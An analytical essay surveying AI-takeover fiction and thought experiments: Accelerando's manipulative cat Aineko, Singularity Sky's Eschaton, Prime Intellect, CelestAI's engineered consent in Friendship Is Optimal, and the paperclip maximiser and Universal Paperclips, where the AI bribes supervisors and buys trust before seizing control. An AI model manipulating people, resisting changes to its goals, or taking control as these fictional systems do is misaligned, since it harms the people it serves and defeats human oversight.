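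The leaflet lists historical research, role-playing, revenge and economic forgery among the possible reasons the Offspring do this. A later bulletin describes them as exploring every possible human experience from the inside. By then the solar system has either six billion people or sixty billion, depending on whether one counts duplicate posthumans and the simulated dead. Unlike AM, which kept five people because it could never make another, the Offspring can make as many as they like and so have no reason to keep anyone in particular. The people who arrive at Saturn are those the Offspring have finished with.

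In the sixth chapter, the aliens at a trading post treat people even more plainly as goods. Amber, by now an upload, wakes there and learns that they have "banked" her for future trade in human minds. "Currency!" she says, unsure whether to laugh. They have revived her because they need her to deal with an intruder, and they offer to pay her with a line of credit.

### Aineko

The family's cat, Aineko, is a machine too. It begins as an upgraded Sony robot pet, and Stross (2003) said in an online discussion, *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, that he adapted its name from Sony's robot dog Aibo, to mean "AI Cat". In the second chapter, Aineko lies on Manfred's pillow and watches him have nightmares. It knows he is suffering and doesn't care, as long as its power supply is clean and no intruders turn up.

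The cat, Aineko, is often nearby when somebody in the family makes a decision that can't be undone. It delivers the slavery papers to Amber and explains them, although the instructions warn her that it is "a perverse beast and cannot be trusted". She wonders whether there is anything behind its talk, but finds it convincing. When a thief takes Aineko in Hong Kong, Amber weeps for her companion of the past year, which gave her the strength to leave her mother. Manfred senses more vaguely that something outside the couple quietly drove him and Pamela apart, though the second chapter doesn't identify it.

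In a comment on the LessWrong post, Stross wrote that Aineko is a superintelligence. It has worked out that people are much easier to handle if it looks like a pet instead of a Dalek, one of the armoured villains of *Doctor Who*. He added that Aineko is the narrator and is not benevolent. Butler expected people to become the machines' pets, whereas Aineko gets much the same control by letting a child believe that she owns it.

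### Disaster or gentle transition

Stross was replying to a blogger who had read the book as a fairly hopeful forecast. The blogger wanted a picture of a world where AI arrives gradually, rival powers keep one another in check, and nobody builds a superintelligence to protect people. *Accelerando* seemed about as optimistic as a coherent picture of that world could be. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) had earlier described the book as the story of our species' "transcendence". Much in the fifth chapter supports both readings. Eight people in ten join the change, a million human civilizations flourish in a corner of the new world-mind, and the narrator announces that death is abolished.

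Stross called *Accelerando* "a lot less optimistic". He wrote that the posthumans outcompete humans, that most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and that the survivors in the ninth are simulations Aineko runs for its own reasons. In May 2026, posting as cstross on Hacker News, he said that the whole species is extinct by the end, apart from simulations or memories. The blogger admitted missing or forgetting the point about Aineko.

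Stross overstates the losses when he describes most of humanity as dead. The population is at least six billion in the eighth chapter, compared with about eleven billion "in various states of life and undeath" one chapter earlier. That is a catastrophe, but most of humanity is not dead. His description better fits the prospects of those six billion, since Saturn holds only a few million and most of the others with bodies are on a planet that is about to become building material.

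The claim about simulations is harder to settle. The ninth chapter reports "numerous human beings" around the brown dwarf and says that their grandparents would mostly recognize them. Nothing in that bulletin indicates that they are copies in a cat's memory. But the narrator also calls them "canned apes" and an "anthropic infestation", terms people don't usually use for their own kind, and a narrator who routinely manipulates people could easily leave something out. In the 2003 discussion, before the last two stories appeared, Stross placed another novel with human characters, *Glasshouse*, several hundred years after *Accelerando*, but he may have changed his mind since. Extinction is a possible reading of the ending, but Stross's later remarks make it much more definite than the text does.

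A bigger problem for the hopeful reading is that it needs the minds in the shells to count as humanity's future, and the blogger concedes that nobody can tell whether the Offspring are conscious. If those minds don't count, humanity has lost its planet and survives only as some refugees around a brown dwarf. The blogger also doubts that the refugees would survive, because a single expansionist mind could take the brown dwarf as well. Another commenter used the novel to explain why such a mind might not expand. The economy near the sun runs so fast that it would change beyond recognition before a probe reached another star, so sending one would never be profitable. The same commenter then suggested a way around this, in which each contract depends on a slightly later one, in a chain ending at the distant star, so that each trader needs to look only a moment ahead. That objection is strong,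 and the bulletins contain no good answer to it.

### The Eschaton's rule

*Singularity Sky*, Stross's first novel, came out in 2003, while *Asimov's* was still running the *Accelerando* stories. In this novel, a single machine decides to remove most people from Earth. An artificial superintelligence called the Eschaton appears in the middle of the twenty-first century, while people are experimenting with faster-than-light travel, and nine tenths of Earth's population vanishes. Strange Horizons puts the event late in the century and says it happened so fast that nobody noticed the machine's arrival. The Eschaton has sent the missing people, alive, through wormholes to planets around other stars, and back in time by a year for every light-year they travelled.

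The Eschaton also leaves a message in which it says that it is not a god, that it is descended from humanity, and that it exists in humanity's future. It then gives a rule: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else." No ordinary signal outruns light, so only events in a limited region of space and time could have helped to cause any given thing. Physicists call this region the thing's past light cone. The Eschaton's past light cone contains the people who built its ancestors and everything that led them to do it. Under relativity, a ship that can travel faster than light could in principle arrive before it left, and its crew might then prevent the Eschaton from existing.

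Omohundro's chess robot protects itself from being switched off. The Eschaton must also protect its own past, which armour and backup copies can't do. It has reason to worry about enemies, too. In *Iron Sunrise, By Charlie Stross*, elfs (2007) complained that the sequel mostly sets the stage for an ongoing battle involving the Eschaton.

In *Singularity Sky*, a state comes close to breaking this rule. A civilization of uploads called the Festival reaches a backward colony of the repressive New Republic and offers advanced machines in return for information and entertainment. Everyone can suddenly have anything, and the colony's old economy collapses. The New Republic sends its navy, although Kara.Reviews' *Singularity Sky* compares this to declaring war on sleep. The navy's plan relies on time travel, and Glenn (2021), in *Best 2003 Adventures (3)*, points out that this would certainly lead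 the Eschaton to devastate the New Republic. Martin Springfield, an engineer who works for the navy, has the secret job of stopping it before it travels through time.

The Eschaton's restraint may reflect self-interest as well as mercy. It moved billions of people when it could have killed them, and it posts a warning before it punishes anyone. But a warning takes it almost no effort, and dealing with one engineer is easier than fighting a war. Killing everybody would have been the surest way to prevent time travel, which suggests that it had some reason to hold back. One possible reason, based on its message, is that it descends from humanity and so has cause to be careful with human history. It may also have some regard for its makers, but it took people from their families without asking and left the remaining tenth to cope with a collapsed world.

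The New Republic is the better evidence. Its people live under censorship and a police state, and the Eschaton leaves the government alone, as it has no objection to tyranny on any planet. If the navy went ahead with its plan to travel in time, the Eschaton would punish the colonists and the people back home along with their rulers, though hardly any of them would have known about the time travel.

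## The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect and Friendship Is Optimal

Readers can only guess how the Eschaton feels about its makers, but Prime Intellect and CelestAI exist to look after people and never stop trying to. In both stories humanity ends up inside a computer, as much of it does in *Accelerando*, and the AI treats other forms of life as a danger or as raw material. Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 but did not put the novel online until 2002. Iceman's novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, fan fiction about the ponies of a children's cartoon, followed in 2012.

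### The First Law at a hospital

Lawrence, the programmer in Williams's novel, builds a series of talking computers that follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people and the Third to protect itself, unless a higher law conflicts. At a demonstration, a reporter says sarcastically that the machine would curl up and die before it hurt a fly. It replies, "Not a fly", but says it would accept destruction to save a person.

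The last of the series is Prime Intellect. The chip company that paid for it threatens to dismantle it unless it does something useful, so it studies the physics of its own chips and discovers in less than a minute that they can move matter anywhere. Lawrence is alarmed and tries to give it three more rules. It accepts bans on changing a person's body or position without permission and on reading minds to predict what people will do. It rejects a ban on manipulating people's surroundings without permission, because that would conflict with what the First Law already requires. Lawrence then remembers the hospital less than two kilometres away. He could still try to shut the machine down with the circuit breakers in the basement, but he loves it and leaves them alone.

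In the hospital, Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and has cancer in every organ, is dying of a morphine overdose. Her nurse, AnneMarie, has been stealing her doses for years, so Caroline lacks the high tolerance her chart shows. Prime Intellect squeezes Caroline's heart until it beats, takes the morphine out of her body molecule by molecule and removes the tumours. It knows so little about anatomy that it uses AnneMarie as a model. It needs more computing power to go further, so it turns rejected silicon crystals into processors. It then reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline is simply old, and that the same thing will happen to everyone on the planet unless something prevents it.

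Prime Intellect acquires resources and improves itself, as Bostrom's theory predicts, but it does so to keep one old woman alive. It also sees no positive reason for nuclear weapons to exist, so it replaces every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one, while keeping the nuclear submarines afloat.

The words "through inaction" cause much of the damage because they make the machine responsible for every death it could prevent, and soon it can prevent all of them. If it only had to avoid causing harm, it could have stayed in its warehouse. Leaving the words out would create a different problem. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a robot psychologist points out that without them a robot could drop a weight over a man's head, knowing it could catch the weight, and then decide not to.

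The word "harm" also causes trouble. Williams writes in the novel's jacket copy that Lawrence had not realized how much harm his creation could perceive, or what it might have to do to prevent it. Lawrence was probably thinking of snipers and drowning swimmers, but Prime Intellect also counts old age as harm, which makes the aging of everyone on Earth an emergency.

Prime Intellect's solution is to rebuild the universe, an event the characters call the Change. Williams explains in *Technical Background* that he had to assume the universe is a big computer that a machine with enough control could rewrite. The entry *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, describes the result as a "Lotus-Eater Machine", a pleasant illusion that nobody leaves. People live in Cyberspace, get nearly anything they ask for and come back to life if they die.

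### Four hundred inactive worlds

Almost six hundred years later, Caroline rows and sails for 186 days across Lawrence's private planet to accuse him of murder. Hundreds of worlds had life on them before the Change. Lawrence says that they are only inactive, but when she presses him, he admits that they are unlikely to become active again, and she replies, "Then they're dead."

Prime Intellect stopped these four hundred inhabited worlds because Lawrence had defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens. Under the First Law, it therefore has to consider any danger the aliens pose to people, but not the harm it does to the aliens. They might one day learn to do to humanity what Prime Intellect has done to them. The chance is very small, but there is nothing to weigh against it. Psychband used similar reasoning when it warned Ixmal about a single cell. Ixmal was too vain to listen, whereas Prime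 Intellect is conscientious enough to act on even a very small risk.

Prime Intellect's definition of a human being has also drifted. At first it recognized people by their DNA, their brains and their use of language. But in Cyberspace some people turned themselves into animals and others gave up their bodies. Prime Intellect decided that it still had to serve them, apparently because they had started out in human bodies and still wanted things from it. Lawrence thinks Prime Intellect now regards a human being as "an information structure that gives it stuff to do". Caroline objects that this is circular, since the machine serves humans and humans are whatever it serves.

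Under a strict definition of "human", anyone who became a wolf would have lost Prime Intellect's protection. The loose definition gives the aliens a little hope, because as people grow stranger, the aliens look more human by comparison and Prime Intellect becomes less sure that the Change was right.

Lawrence can watch this doubt on an old television set. For any action, the machine divides the harm of acting by the harm of not acting, and it has to act when the ratio falls below one. The ratio for reversing the Change was once 37. It fell to about 12 when Caroline drove AnneMarie insane in Cyberspace, and has since fallen slowly to 4.6.

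AnneMarie now does nothing but stimulate the pleasure centres of her brain. The ban on mind reading doesn't prevent this, because users tell Prime Intellect which neurons to stimulate and it never has to work out what those neurons do. Prime Intellect still classes such people as human, but it has doubts. If they have stopped being human, the Change has in effect killed them. Caroline sees that she can use these doubts and begins to talk.

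| What Caroline or Lawrence says | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Caroline has not considered herself human since the Change | 3.8 |
| It is too late for people like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
| More people will fall into the same trap, and the machine will have to help them | 2.8 |
| Given enough time, everybody will | 1.4 |
| The Change will therefore cause more death than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence agrees with her | 1.002 |
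| Lawrence asks the machine to start stimulating his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

Prime Intellect now has to reverse the Change but lacks the resources to do it. The island and the sky disintegrate, along with the minds of the two people watching.

### Caroline's case against the Change

Caroline's point about time holds if the yearly risk of falling into the trap never shrinks towards zero. At a constant risk of one in ten thousand, fewer than 6 percent of people would have succumbed in the 590 years since the Change, but half would after about seven thousand years and 99 percent after forty-six thousand. If people learned from AnneMarie and the risk kept falling quickly enough, some would never succumb. Lawrence doesn't raise this possibility, perhaps because he has spent most of six centuries alone on an island and is already partly persuaded.

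Caroline's conclusion about the number of deaths is much weaker. Everyone alive at the time of the Change would otherwise have died within about a century, so even if they were all lost to pleasure thousands of years later, the Change would still have postponed their deaths. People born in Cyberspace could add to the total, but they too would have been mortal in the old universe. The four hundred worlds are a far better reason to undo the Change. Caroline mentions them to Lawrence, but she hardly uses them in arguing with Prime Intellect, and it gives them little weight.

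Caroline's real complaint is that people need something to fight for, which is close to Williams's own view. In his essay on the novel, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he argues that happiness is a state but life is a process, and that even a puzzle is fun only because solving it changes us. His example is the skilled card counters he met in casinos, who could barely hide their boredom even though they could win or lose tens of thousands of dollars an hour. Cyberspace gives everyone that kind of mastery forever.

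*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* contains some evidence against Caroline. Lawrence says that most people are glad to be rid of pain and death. Caroline belongs to a minority called Death Jockeys, who arrange to be hurt and killed for sport. She resents Prime Intellect for remaking everyone's life without permission, but she doesn't ask anyone outside the island whether they want the Change undone. Lawrence warns her that the most likely result is that everything will lock up and nothing will ever happen again, so she is risking the lives of everyone in Cyberspace, who by then outnumber the aliens who lived on the four hundred worlds.

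The ending leaves unclear how much harm Caroline has done. She and Lawrence find themselves in an empty world, apparently mortal, and have children there. Williams suggests in his essay that Prime Intellect may really have broken down, in which case everybody else seems to be gone. But if the pair later wake up in Cyberspace, the machine has been working all along and gave them hardship because it had learned that people's requests are a poor guide to what they need. It might then make them forget. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams describes a sequel that he has never finished. It starts from the assumption that everybody wakes up, though he adds that it won't be quite that simple.

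In that version nobody has died, but Caroline has lost, because her few words about wanting a struggle would have given Prime Intellect a reason to override people's requests. Its readiness to grant those requests was the only control people had over it.

Williams blames the disaster on Lawrence, who could have given the machine a stronger ethical system and chose to release it. He borrows an explanation from theorists of the singularity, by which he means the moment when an AI smarter than people transforms the world. They would say that Prime Intellect lacks "supergoals", lasting purposes that rank above its immediate tasks, and so it acts on whatever people happen to want. This explains why it helped AnneMarie destroy herself, but not why the aliens died, since a supergoal about the long-term flourishing of human beings would not have saved them.

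### Satisfying values through friendship and ponies

Hanna, the programmer in *Friendship Is Optimal*, is more careful than Lawrence. She runs a game studio and is one of the world's leading experts on AI. The toy company Hasbro commissions her studio to make the game Equestria Online, and she creates CelestAI, an artificial version of the game's ruler, Princess Celestia. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI's basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, and the process is to be "completely consensual". CelestAI must obtain people's consent before uploading them, which gives them a protection against being seized that people in Lawrence's universe did not have.

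CelestAI's goal to "satisfy values" has no upper limit. More hardware means longer and richer lives for more minds, so she always has a use for another planet. The phrase "through friendship and ponies" limits how she may pursue the goal, and the word "ponies" is why she wants everyone to leave Earth. Making an accountant happy in his own kitchen doesn't serve her goal, because he isn't a pony, so she wants him to move to Equestria and become one. A machine that only satisfied values might also have preferred uploads, since simulated people are easier to please, but it could have left a farmer on his farm if he valued that most.

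Once the people have gone, CelestAI turns the Earth into hardware for Equestria and spreads to other stars. Her definition of "human" excludes alien civilizations, so she uses their planets as raw material too. TV Tropes lists what the inhabitants of those planets must have endured among the story's frightening ideas. In Lawrence's novel, aliens at least counted as a threat. CelestAI understands friendship in detail, but she treats aliens much as a machine built to calculate digits of pi would treat people.

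The idea that an AI's goal can be a sentence is the weak point for a reader who wants a forecast. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the site that hosts the novella, objects that "Nothing looks like CelestAI!" It argues that neither the Go program AlphaGo nor the GPT language models have the kind of utility function the story imagines, which is a single measure of success that the system tries to maximize. The post also denies that any of these systems were agents, a judgement about 2023 that has held up less well than the point about goals. But people still write instructions for machines in words, and Hanna's mistake is possible wherever a machine takes such an instruction further than its writer did.

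### Whether the pony is the same person

CelestAI's scanner destroys the brain while copying it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival if the replica has your memories and character, even if it isn't strictly you. People who accept this can regard Equestria as a rescue.

If the scanner left the brain unharmed, the patient would get out of the chair and see a pony on the screen who remembered sitting down in it. She probably wouldn't let anyone shoot her just because the pony was carrying on with her life. Destroying the brain during the scan prevents this situation, but it doesn't make the pony a better continuation of her. Parfit would answer that she was wrong to care so much about being the one in the chair. The disagreement is over whether that answer is comforting, and the story can't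 settle it, because a perfect copy would report that it had survived either way.

Caroline tells Lawrence that she has been attractive, pregnant, old, sick and then young again, and that her personality seems to have changed each time her body did. If she is right, even a perfect copy could become a different person after a few years in a pony's body. Prime Intellect instead treats the mind as the person. Both views allow for a good deal of change, since people at eighty are not much like the children they once were.

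One reader of Iceman's story makes a weaker claim. In *Friendship is Optimal*, a forum thread on the Eldraeverse, a science fiction setting, the reader says that most people continue as "minds recognizably descended from their previous iterations" and have their values satisfied. The reader thinks this is absurdly lucky by the standards of amateurs who try to build gods, especially as others in the story are trying to build their own. The comparison is fair, since most machines in this kind of fiction leave no survivors. But we could also describe our grandchildren as recognizably descended from us, and few people would agree to die today because their grandchildren will live on.

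### How CelestAI gets a yes

The same reader wants "rather tighter consent rules", which is reasonable. CelestAI understands human psychology, thinks far faster than anyone she talks to and has growing influence over the world outside the game. TV Tropes suggests that she could arrange events so that almost anyone, however reluctant at first, would agree to upload, and points to her manipulation of a character named Lars. She doesn't need to force him because she can help to bring about the right moment to ask.

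The rule also favors agreement, since a refusal lasts only until the next time she asks, while an agreement is permanent because the brain is gone. Someone who would say no on 999 days out of a thousand has less than a 3 percent chance of holding out through ten years of daily requests. Caroline's argument about the pleasure trap was similar. If people can enter but never leave, even a small risk of entering will eventually bring in nearly everyone. Requiring the same answer on a hundred separate days would help with bad moods, but not with an adviser who could plan all hundred days.

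Even if CelestAI never lied, each departure would put pressure on those who remained. The first person to upload leaves a working town behind. Later the doctor goes, and then the people who run the power station, until staying means living in a ruin. TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* describes *Always Say No*, a spin-off by another writer, Defoloce. In it, most people have uploaded and civilization has nearly collapsed, and CelestAI recruits a former soldier named Greg to reach people who are now willing to go. They consent, but they might have refused while society still functioned.

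Consent still matters even when it is engineered. CelestAI has to leave a determined person alone, which Prime Intellect never did, and people on Earth often make irreversible decisions under pressure. An old man who moves into a care home because his village has emptied out has made a real choice. But the nurse who invites him in didn't empty the village, whereas CelestAI spent years emptying Earth. Consent is normally evidence that an arrangement suits the person who gives it. When the party asking has also shaped the alternatives and can predict the answer, consent is mostly evidence of that party's skill at obtaining it.

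### Readers on the endings

According to TV Tropes, some readers needed to be told that *Friendship Is Optimal* is cosmic horror and not wish-fulfillment. Their mistake is understandable, because the uploaded characters are happy, have friends, and are ruled by a machine that attends closely to what each of them wants. The horror is mostly in how they came to be uploaded and in what the machine did to the rest of the universe, and neither would trouble the characters once they are living contentedly as ponies.

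Williams's readers face almost the opposite problem, because Cyberspace has made his main characters miserable. *Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2014) contrasts him with the Australian novelist Greg Egan, whose immortal societies find meaning without death, and places Williams in a school that considers posthuman life hopeless and cold. The contrast fits the novel better than its author, who writes in his essay that we need such machines because our own values have reached the limit of what they can sanely handle. He thinks a stable immortality would have to include some way of undoing growth, such as gradual forgetting, and that people would find it unpleasant. Egan's characters and Caroline might agree about almost everything except whether an endless life can keep changing without undoing growth.

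The loss of other species is the hardest part of either ending to defend, though neither dispute has much to do with it. Some real writers defend replacing humanity, but admirers of Equestria don't have to, because they think people survive there. Williams says flatly in his essay that most animals are conscious and that no existing machine is. If he is right about animals, CelestAI's conversion of the Earth destroys an enormous number of minds, and humans can't consent on their behalf.

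People who care about animals also lose something. Suppose a biologist has spent her life trying to save whales. In Equestria, CelestAI can show her a sea full of them, but she wanted whales to exist whether or not she ever saw one. A machine can satisfy the biologist without satisfying that value if it deceives her or gets her permission to change what she wants. The honest way to satisfy it would be to leave some whales in the sea, but CelestAI uses the water for other purposes.

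On the afternoon Prime Intellect gains its powers, Lawrence is watching pigeons from a park bench and wishing he had something to give them. So Prime Intellect creates some bread, and they feed the birds together.

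## The paperclip maximiser and the game Universal Paperclips

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary superintelligence whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Its goal doesn't mention people, unlike the badly defined goals of Prime Intellect and CelestAI, so it treats them only as obstacles or material. The idea first appeared in 2003, in a philosophy paper and a passing remark on a mailing list. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned it into *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player plays as the AI.

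### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the squiggle

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, mentions paperclips in only two sentences. The first is in a list of ways a superintelligence would differ from earlier technology. There he writes that human slaves are rarely willing, but a machine might serve people without any wish to rebel, or its only goal might be to make paperclips, and it might resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing such a machine's goals, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

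Neither sentence mentions anyone dying, so the reader has to infer the deaths from the Earth becoming a factory. Bostrom spends longer on why the machine would keep its goal. He compares it to friendship, since a friend who wanted to become someone who would hurt you is not really your friend. He offers this as good news, because a friendly machine would stay friendly, but a machine built to make paperclips would keep its goal too. He nevertheless recommended building superintelligence with great care and "as soon as possible", because he thought it could reduce other dangers, such as warfare with nanotechnology.

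In March 2003, Yudkowsky told the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, that the hostile AIs he had in mind would have no qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom's paper went online about five months later, in early August, after a conference, but he must have written it some time before, so the dates don't show who thought of the example first. The two men knew each other's work, and Bostrom cites Yudkowsky twice in the paper, though not for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes that he wrote an even earlier message about them, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

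Editors of the wiki on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, first credited the example to Bostrom, then to conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and later to Yudkowsky alone. They also renamed the entry from *Paperclip maximizer* to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, because Yudkowsky now rejects the usual interpretation of the example.

The dispute is about where the machine's goal comes from. Researchers distinguish outer alignment, which means giving a system the right goal, from inner alignment, which means making sure the system acquires the goal its makers gave it. Bostrom's programmers give the machine the wrong goal, so a more careful instruction might have helped them. It would have made no difference in Yudkowsky's version, where the makers aim at something other than paperclips but lose control of what the machine comes to value. The most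 efficient way to satisfy those values happens to be making a tiny molecular shape like a paperclip.

Yudkowsky explained his intention about fifteen years after the 2003 message, which is consistent with either version. In the message, he wrote of "manufacturing" paperclips but did not explain how the machine acquired that goal. The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" were not yet in use.

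In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the example to a wide audience, Bostrom moved it to a factory, where an AI managing production has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. He also considers an AI that has to make exactly one million. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps turning matter into equipment for checking. Each new machine adds very little confidence, but the AI's goal gives it no reason to stop. Yudkowsky has complained that people now imagine an AI at a paperclip company that follows its orders too thoroughly, a reading that Bostrom's factory probably encouraged.

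In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the machine as one that always chooses the action with the highest expected score, where the score is the sum of the seconds each paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe. One clip that lasts a million years counts as much as a million clips that last a year each, so durability matters as well as output. As for people, Yudkowsky writes, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

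In a later exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky described a living person as an opportunity cost, meaning the value the machine gives up by leaving that person alone. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found some of Yudkowsky's other premises too full of jargon to judge. A person contains about four grams of iron, enough for a few steel clips, so the machine would gain much more from the land and energy that people use, and from being safe from interference.

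Omohundro called his chess robot a sociopath, and the paperclip maximiser could be described in similar terms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to calling it a "psychopath" because the word implies a departure from human norms, which never applied to this machine. He thinks the word suits it no better than it suits a nuclear weapon.

### Selling clips and earning trust

Lantz, who directed the Game Center at New York University, began *Universal Paperclips* to teach himself the programming language JavaScript. He expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months. According to *2017*, a history of the game from the series *50 Years of Text Games*, two million people played it. It is a clicker game, a genre in which players click to raise a number and then buy upgrades that raise it faster. The screen shows almost nothing but plain text, buttons and numbers.

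The player starts with a single button that makes one paperclip. Clips sell for 25 cents each at first, and a lower price increases demand. The player spends the money on wire, advertising and machines that make clips automatically. After 2,000 clips the player can also add processors and memory, but the public's trust in the AI limits how much.

The player earns trust for reaching production targets, and the Universal Paperclips Wiki mentions targets of 21,000, 34,000, 55,000 and 89,000 clips. Each target is the sum of the two before it, so they grow by about 60 percent a time. The machine eventually needs 100 points of trust to take over. If the pattern continued, getting there through production alone would take more than a sextillion clips (10²¹), so the machine does people some favours:

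| Project | Cost | Trust earned |
|---|---|---|
| Cure male pattern baldness | 20,000 operations | 20 |
| Cure cancer | 25,000 operations | 10 |
| Achieve world peace | 30,000 operations and 15,000 yomi | 12 |
| Stop global warming | 50,000 operations and 4,500 yomi | 15 |

Operations are units of computing, and the machine earns yomi by running strategy tournaments. The player unlocks the four projects with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which Lantz named after Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. The cure for baldness takes the fewest operations of the four and earns twice as much trust as the cure for cancer. The machine also buys out its biggest rival and gives its supervisors cash. The first gift is $500,000, and the amount doubles each time.

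Prime Intellect removed Caroline's tumours because it had to prevent harm. Lantz's machine cures cancer because doing so leads to more paperclips, which is also why it writes a catchy jingle. Since the cure works, people have no obvious way to tell whether the machine is trying to prevent harm or make paperclips.

The first stage ends with the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". Building them only unlocks another button, which releases them for 100 trust. The button's text includes the phrase "a new era of trust", which Lantz also uses for Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* points out that Lantz never reveals how the drones work, though they put the whole world under the AI's control. Yudkowsky told *Wired* that he approved of this part because the AI waits until it is ready and so avoids a long war.

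### From the Earth to the last gram

Once the drones are released, money, prices and public demand no longer matter, and any unused trust disappears. The player starts tracking the available matter. *2017* reproduces a screen showing 5.9 octillion (5.9 × 10²⁷) grams of it, close to the real mass of the Earth. Harvester drones collect the matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories made of paperclips turn the wire into more clips.

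On that screen the harvesters are collecting 4.8 quadrillion grams a second. All the people in the world together weigh roughly 400 trillion grams, so the drones could collect everyone in less than a tenth of a second. The displayed figure for available matter wouldn't change, because it moves in steps of a hundred septillion grams. Collecting the whole planet would take about 39,000 years at that speed, but the player keeps adding drones, and two of the upgrades make them 100 and 1,000 times more effective. When no matter is left, the player can spend five octillion clips to dismantle the facilities on Earth and go into space.

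In the third stage, the player launches probes that copy themselves, and divides a limited amount of trust among eight abilities, including speed, copying, repair and combat. One screen shows 2,385 probes launched and 77.6 octillion descendants, of which 5.9 octillion have been lost to "value drift". These lost probes no longer pursue the goal of making clips and have become Drifters, which attack the loyal probes. Like its makers before it, the machine needs capable helpers but can't be sure what they will want. Bostrom's argument about the friend explains why the machine keeps its own goal, but it doesn't show that imperfect copies will keep it too.

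In Lantz's game, the player can build a Monument to the Driftwar Fallen, but there is no monument to humanity. The Driftwar monument takes 50 nonillion clips (5 × 10³¹), which have the mass of more than eight thousand Earths if each clip weighs a gram. The game also has a Threnody for the Heroes, a lament for probes that died in battle. Both projects earn honour, which the player can use to raise the limit on the probes' trust.

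When the probes have used up the universe, the Emperor of Drift, who speaks for the rebel Drifters, offers the machine exile in a new world where it can still have a purpose. Accepting restarts the game with a small bonus. A player who refuses wipes out the Drifters and then takes the machine apart for its material, first some of its memory, then the probes, drones, factories, strategy engine and processors, and finally the rest of the memory. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Disassemble Memory*, this leaves 100 grams of wire, which the player must make into clips by hand before the credits appear. The final count is 30 septendecillion, a three followed by 55 zeros.

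JavaScript can't count one clip at a time up to the game's final total. It stores numbers to about sixteen digits, so near that total, consecutive values it can store are about 5 × 10³⁹ clips apart, which at a gram per clip is roughly the mass of 900 billion Earths. Lantz had to overwrite individual digits on the screen to show the count slowing down at the end.

Lantz's machine can make more clips only from its own parts, so it no longer has the reason that Omohundro's chess robot had for staying switched on. Dismantling itself may still be hasty by Yudkowsky's definition, which counts each clip for every second it lasts, because nobody will be left to look after the clips. Exile might even be the better choice if the machine believed the Emperor and clips in another universe counted. Refusing exile makes most sense if the machine cares only about the clips in this universe and expects them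 to last.

### How the player forgets about people

People appear in the game mostly as public demand and trust. Clips pile up unsold when demand is low, and the computer stops growing when trust runs out. After an hour of adjusting prices, a player is likely to be relieved when the HypnoDrones make demand irrelevant. The game shows no bodies or empty streets, and it has no population count. The player is also busy at that moment, because production has stopped and they need to find a new source of wire.

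In Lantz's code, a variable called "humanFlag" determines what the player needs to add a processor. While it is on, a new processor requires human trust. When it is zero, after the end of humanity, a new processor requires a gift from the swarm of drones instead.

Lantz wanted players to notice how absorbed they had become. In an interview quoted in the same history, he points out that they are intelligent yet "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal to make paperclips", which he regards as first-hand experience of the orthogonality thesis. VICE described the thought experiment as a natural match for the clicker genre, in which players already collect things so that they can collect more things. Rhizome's reviewer felt less like the AI than like an amateur researcher lending it a computer on which to rehearse an extinction.

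Yudkowsky praised the game for helping people understand what it is like to be something "very, very, very not human". That seems only partly right. A player loses sight of other values for an evening, partly because nobody is really getting hurt, whereas the machine has no other values. Players can also stop, and Lantz gave the game a definite ending so that they would. The game is better evidence of how a person can focus on a number and forget everything else than of how an artificial mind would work.

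The novelist Charles Yu drew a different lesson from it. He said that humanity would not be the protagonist of a machine takeover, and that the takeover might not resemble a story at all. The first stage of Lantz's game does resemble a story, with rivals, bribes and a betrayal. After people are gone, the game is mostly production figures until the Drifters rebel and give the player an enemy to fight.

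### Trivial goals and real AI

Critics say paperclips are the wrong thing to worry about. Diehm (2024), in *Personhood in the Paperclip World*, calls the idea "somewhat naive", an AI apocalypse for the industrial era. He contrasts it with today's language models and illustrates his essay with a scam YouTube advertisement that used a fake Jennifer Aniston. An example about one danger needn't cover others, such as fraud. The machine in the example does sound like factory equipment, but a story about superintelligence can start from a language model, as Gwern's later story about an AI called Clippy does.

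The goal is deliberately trivial. The LessWrong entry explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine and that paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. If the machine had killed everyone to end cancer, readers might have argued about the value of ending cancer. Bostrom has said that the goal "could be anything". The disadvantage of a silly goal is that people blame the disaster on a silly mistake and conclude that a sensible request would have prevented it.

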